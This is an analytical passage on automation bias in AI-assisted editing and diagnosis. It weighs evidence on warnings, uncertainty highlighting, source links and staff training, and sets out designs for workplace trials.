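Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to do less when others share a duty. The registration of the Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists it as a possible reason doctors accept wrong advice, along with fatigue, overconfidence in technology and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness. These hypotheses motivated the trial, but it compares correct with incorrect advice, so it can't test any of them separately.

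The consultants let errors through even though they had no colleague to catch them. Each submitted an individual answer that could affect a bonus. They may have shifted some of the responsibility to the software instead, but the researchers did not measure that. Lawyers are also personally responsible for what they file, and some still file invented cases. Clear responsibility is evidently not enough to prevent errors, though these examples can't show how many more there would be without it.

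Shared review could matter more in an office where several people handle each text. Suppose a reviewer who works alone catches 60% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 84%. But if each catches only 30% because they expect the other to read the text too, together they would catch 51%, fewer than one careful reviewer working alone. The health ministry official may approve her briefing quickly because the head of communications will read it, while the head of communications assumes that the official has checked the references.

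A ministry could test this by planting the same errors in two sets of practice texts and telling reviewers that a colleague will read one set after them but nobody will read the other. It could also split the work between the two reviewers, with one looking up every reference and figure and the other comparing the text with the original. Each would then know that any error left in her part would be attributed to her.

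## Does training make people heed warnings, and do other measures do more?

Employers who train staff to use an AI tool often also rely on a warning in the tool, such as a line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes. Training might make the warning more effective, because staff who have seen the tool fail may take the warning more seriously and know how to check its output. How much training could add depends partly on how well the warning works without it.

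### Warnings without training

General warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add. Their narrative review tabulates 18 studies, but doesn't explain how they searched for them or combine the results statistically. Only three of the studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. Nearly all 18 measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking, so when a warning fails, we usually can't tell whether people overlooked it, read it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

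*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that warning. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning took its advice in much the same way with or without the warning. The review doesn't give the size of the trial or either reliance rate, so a modest effect remains possible.

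A second experiment, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), tested ChatGPT's own notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The researchers divided 603 US adults into six groups. One group read an unrelated article, and the others read a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated how far they agreed with claims supporting the theory. Those who saw the notice after the article agreed about as much as those who read the article without it, and a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by nearly six to one. The notice also made no clear difference to their trust in AI-generated information.

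The experiment can't provide either reliance rate, because it measured agreement with an economic theory rather than approval of a wrong edit, and nobody read a sound article on the subject. But it resembles the situation of an official who reads a persuasive AI summary on a subject she doesn't know well.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report the most favourable result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people recruited online two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

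On LSAT questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people without the reminder switched to the AI's answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong, a difference of 10 percentage points. With the reminder, they switched 71% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong, a difference of 27 points. Two other measures in the experiment, which changed the appearance or content of the advice, did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

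This evidence for disclaimers is weaker than it appears. The reminder did not clearly improve that ability on the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind across both tasks, using three definitions of reliance for the beans, and only one passed the usual 5% threshold. If none of the measures worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one passing.

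Even so, Blanchard and colleagues are too harsh in citing this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Bo and colleagues measured people's answers and confidence, not their awareness of errors, and the reminder was the only intervention that seemed to make reliance more appropriate. They also mention a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance. Spearing and colleagues describe a less consistent result from Kreps and colleagues. In that study, a disclaimer made Democrats doubt a political story that suited their views but not one that didn't, and it had the reverse effect on Republicans. A standing warning may help some people on some tasks, but an employer can't rely on it.

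### Why people pass over warnings

Some people never read the warning, as Government Communications argued with its comparison to nut allergies. Those who do read it are usually trying to finish a task, not to assess the tool. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on conversation which found that people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker's statement is true unless something prompts them.

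A general warning such as "Check important info" also leaves readers to work out which claims in a 529-word article are doubtful. Spearing and colleagues also gave one group a longer text on why AI-generated information can be biased or invented. This text reduced people's trust in such information, but not the article's influence on them. The researchers suggest that readers had become more sceptical of AI but knew too little economics to find the flaws in the argument.

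Repetition is another likely reason people ignore warnings. Bo and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. They expect a standing disclaimer to work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, and Spearing and colleagues' participants saw the notice once, but an editor may see the same line several thousand times a year. Neither experiment could measure how quickly the effect wears off, so Bo and colleagues' result on the LSAT questions may be close to the best a disclaimer can do.

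A flag on a particular passage gives more information than a standing notice, but it can lose its effect too. Suppose a tool flags 80% of wrong edits and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. If a share p of all edits is wrong, the share of flagged edits that are wrong is:

0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

When 5% of edits are wrong, about 30% of the flags mark a real error. When a better model reduces the error rate to 1%, only 7.5% of flags do, and a user has to check about 13 flagged edits to find one mistake. Users then have more reason to ignore the flags, even though the flagging is as accurate as before. Bo and colleagues mention showing warnings only when error rates are particularly high, which would reduce false alarms but leave more errors unflagged.

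### Does training change the response to a warning?

Training could make people respond more strongly to a warning, or it could add its own effect to the warning's. To find out which, researchers have to give some people the training, some the warning, some both and some neither. Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, with 620 people, came close to this design.

The lesson was a 301-word text about how AI systems pick up human biases and invent statistics, quotations and experts. The warning was a 77-word correction after the article. Unlike a disclaimer, it told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it outlined the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The table shows how much less people agreed with the article's claims than those who read only the article.

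| What people read besides the article | Fall in agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lesson only | 0.25 (could be chance) |
| Correction only | 0.36 |
| Lesson and correction | About 0.63 |

The last figure is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the groups were equal in size. It is almost exactly the sum of the other two, so the correction seems to have worked about as well on people who had read the lesson as on those who hadn't. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction may work better once readers distrust its target, but the results are explained equally well if the lesson and the correction had separate effects that simply added together. The experiment was too small to settle this, since the lesson could plausibly have cancelled the correction's effect or doubled it.

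Only the people who received both the lesson and the correction agreed about as much as those who had never read the misleading arguments. That is encouraging for an employer who plans to combine training with warnings. But the lesson was a single page read just before the article, not a course taken months earlier, and the correction was much more definite than anything an editing tool normally displays. A tool that could establish that a passage was misleading could remove it instead of flagging it.

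Blanchard and colleagues' table lists no study that trained some users and then varied the warning they saw in an AI tool. An employer could run one by adding a second random division to the trial of a course described earlier. Half the trained staff and half the untrained staff would review edits with flags, and the others would review the same edits without them. The effect of training on people's response to the flags would be:

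(T₀ − T₁) − (U₀ − U₁)

T is the over-reliance rate among trained staff and U is the rate among untrained staff, where 0 means without flags and 1 means with flags. Suppose flags reduce over-reliance from 50% to 40% among untrained staff and from 45% to 25% among trained staff. The reduction is 20 percentage points with training and 10 without it, so training adds 10 points to the effect of the flags.

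If each person saw one planted error, detecting this would take about 726 people in each of the four groups, or 2,900 in all. That is nearly four times the 770 needed to detect a 10-point effect of the course itself. With ten planted errors per person and the same correlation of 0.2 as before, about 200 people per group would be enough. Few employers could do this alone, but several ministries that use the same tool could pool their staff.

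The test texts would need to include some unflagged errors and some flagged edits that are correct, because otherwise people could score well by rejecting everything flagged and accepting the rest. The software should also record whether people open the source, which would show whether training made them check more often or just reject more edits. A second test, after people have worked with the flags daily for several months, would measure alarm fatigue.

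Training seems more likely to strengthen users' response to a flag than their response to a standing notice. A standing notice repeats what a basic course teaches, that output may be wrong. A flag shows the user where to look, and a good course teaches her how to check that passage. This prediction is based on how the two measures work, and the trial could prove it wrong.

### Measures that act while people work

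A tool can change what users see or do as they read its output, instead of warning them in general terms. Bo and colleagues tested two such measures alongside the reminder. One highlighted words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. The other presented the case for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending. In the bean task, any movement towards advice that was worse than the person's own estimate counts as over-reliance.

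| | Over-reliance: LSAT | Under-reliance: LSAT | Over-reliance: beans | Under-reliance: beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points but appeared to increase under-reliance by 14, though that increase could be due to chance. An editor who responded the same way to 1,000 AI edits, 5% of them wrong, would accept nine fewer wrong edits and reject 133 more right ones. People also took longer to read highlighted advice and rated it as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring than ordinary advice.

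One reason may be that people misunderstood the colours. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would do just as well, as with "big" and "large", and it may give a high probability to a false date. The colours therefore indicate uncertainty about wording, which isn't the same as uncertainty about facts. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain", but not how the software had calculated that uncertainty. Bo and colleagues suggest that people might use the highlighting better with more training. This is one of the clearest cases for teaching people about a specific feature rather than about AI in general.

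A tool can also signal uncertainty in words. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. An editing tool would have to put such a phrase in a comment beside the text so that it doesn't end up in the finished document.

In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong, but links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues, who describe the experiment without giving effect sizes, think links help because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping people check it.

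However, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product designers, warns that people may trust output more just because it has sources. A press officer who sees three links under a paragraph may assume that somebody has checked them. The links make checking easier only if she opens them, and their main drawback is the time this takes.

A tool can withhold its answer until users have given their own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested such features with people making decisions about nutrition. Welzel and Vincent report that the features reduced over-reliance, but that measures with this benefit often reduce usability and satisfaction too.

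People can still over-rely on AI advice after making their own judgement first. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered alone before seeing any advice. When the AI then gave a wrong LSAT answer that differed from theirs, people who saw ordinary advice switched to it 56% of the time. The rate might have been higher without the first answer, but the experiment can't show by how much because no group saw the advice immediately. Across all the groups, participants also gained more confidence on the LSAT questions when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly.

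Before opening the tool's summary, the user could list the three findings she expects it to include. She would have to at least skim the original to do that, and she might then notice if one of the findings was missing. This would add perhaps ten minutes for a 40-page report, which may be reasonable for a public briefing. For a grammar check, she could use her existing text as the first judgement and compare the new version with it.

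A stronger measure is to make people work out the AI's answer for themselves. In the bean-estimation task, this reduced over-reliance by 28 points but more than tripled under-reliance. Relative to their first attempt, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given ordinary advice. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort and kept their own estimate.

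*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested pauses meant to come only when people were likely to go wrong. Lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, in sequences of 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

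The researchers then showed people reasons the AI might be wrong when their trust was high, and reasons it might be right when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, depending on the setting. Forced pauses at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance but did not reduce under-reliance.

This method would be hard to use in an editing tool. The software timed its interventions using the trust people reported after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Few editors would tolerate rating their trust after every paragraph. They also seldom learn which edits were wrong, so their trust might not follow the tool's performance in the same way.

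Welzel and Vincent built an editor for writing with AI. The user pastes in any AI output she has consulted, and bars at the side show in real time how closely her draft resembles it, for example in wording and structure. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One noticed a bar jump when she pasted in some text, and another tried to keep the bars low. A third concluded from the bars that he could use more of the AI's suggestions.

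Welzel and Vincent did not measure errors or either reliance rate, and resemblance is a poor guide to accuracy. A writer can lower the bars by rewording a sentence but keeping its invented statistic, and can raise them by accepting a good correction. The interface may help students who want to know how much of an essay is their own, but so far there is no reason to expect it to help an editor find mistakes.

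Their main experiment suggests that a simpler change, having the tool offer an outline instead of a complete answer, might leave more of the thinking to the writer. When the AI provided a complete answer, 12.8% of the distinct words in that answer and the person's own text combined appeared in both, compared with 10.4% for people who hadn't seen the answer. When the AI provided only bullet points, the figures were 8.7% and 8.2%, a difference that could be chance. However, the complete answers and the bullet points were used for different writing tasks, so the task itself could explain the result.

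### Should employers put design before training?

One argument for changing the design of AI tools is that design contributes to over-reliance. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, states in its framework that people typically accept wrong output because the system's design makes errors hard to spot. Some of the difficulty arises earlier, when developers train the model using people's ratings of its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which these raters often preferred confident answers, whether or not they were correct. They argue that education may bring diminishing returns if the system encourages over-reliance. A developer could change the confident tone for everyone at once, instead of leaving trainers to teach each new employee to distrust it.

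Design can also reduce the effort of checking, which a course can't do. Welzel and Vincent describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people rely less on AI when checking its advice takes less effort than doing the task themselves. South Africa's draft AI policy has 67 sources. If each source had a link that opened the relevant passage, and this cut a check from three minutes to one, checking them all would take just over an hour instead of more than three. A feature like this is also available to employees who skipped the lesson, as most did in the phishing trial.

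Defenders of training reply that a feature helps only people who know what to do with it. Suppose the health ministry's tool puts a link beside the claim that nurses leave because of low pay. The official opens it, finds a genuine survey and moves on. She needed to notice that the survey covered only one hospital, and to know that the tool may highlight correct words and leave wrong sentences unmarked. Microsoft advises designers to consider novices, who may not know enough to spot mistakes even when they have the sources.

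These features also can't mark omissions. If a summary leaves out the most important finding, there is no sentence to highlight or claim to link. Software that compares two versions is little help with a one-page summary of a 40-page report. To catch an omission, the user still has to know the original well enough to see what is missing, and have practised looking.

Supporters of training and of design changes disagree less than they may appear to. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend user education as well as changes to models and interfaces, and Microsoft includes user education in its framework. None of these experiments compared a course with a design change on the same editing task, so they don't show how much of one could replace the other. The argument for training is more convincing for omissions and changes of meaning, and the argument for design is more convincing for invented references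 and wrong figures, where a link to the exact passage can let users check the text against its source quickly instead of searching for it.

Most employers buy their tools, so they can't retrain the model or redesign the interface, but they can choose between products, switch features on and write the course. It makes sense to choose the tool first, and to prefer one that links each claim to its source passage, because the course can then include practice in checking those links. For example, staff could open 12 links in a training text and find the four where the source is real but doesn't support the claim.
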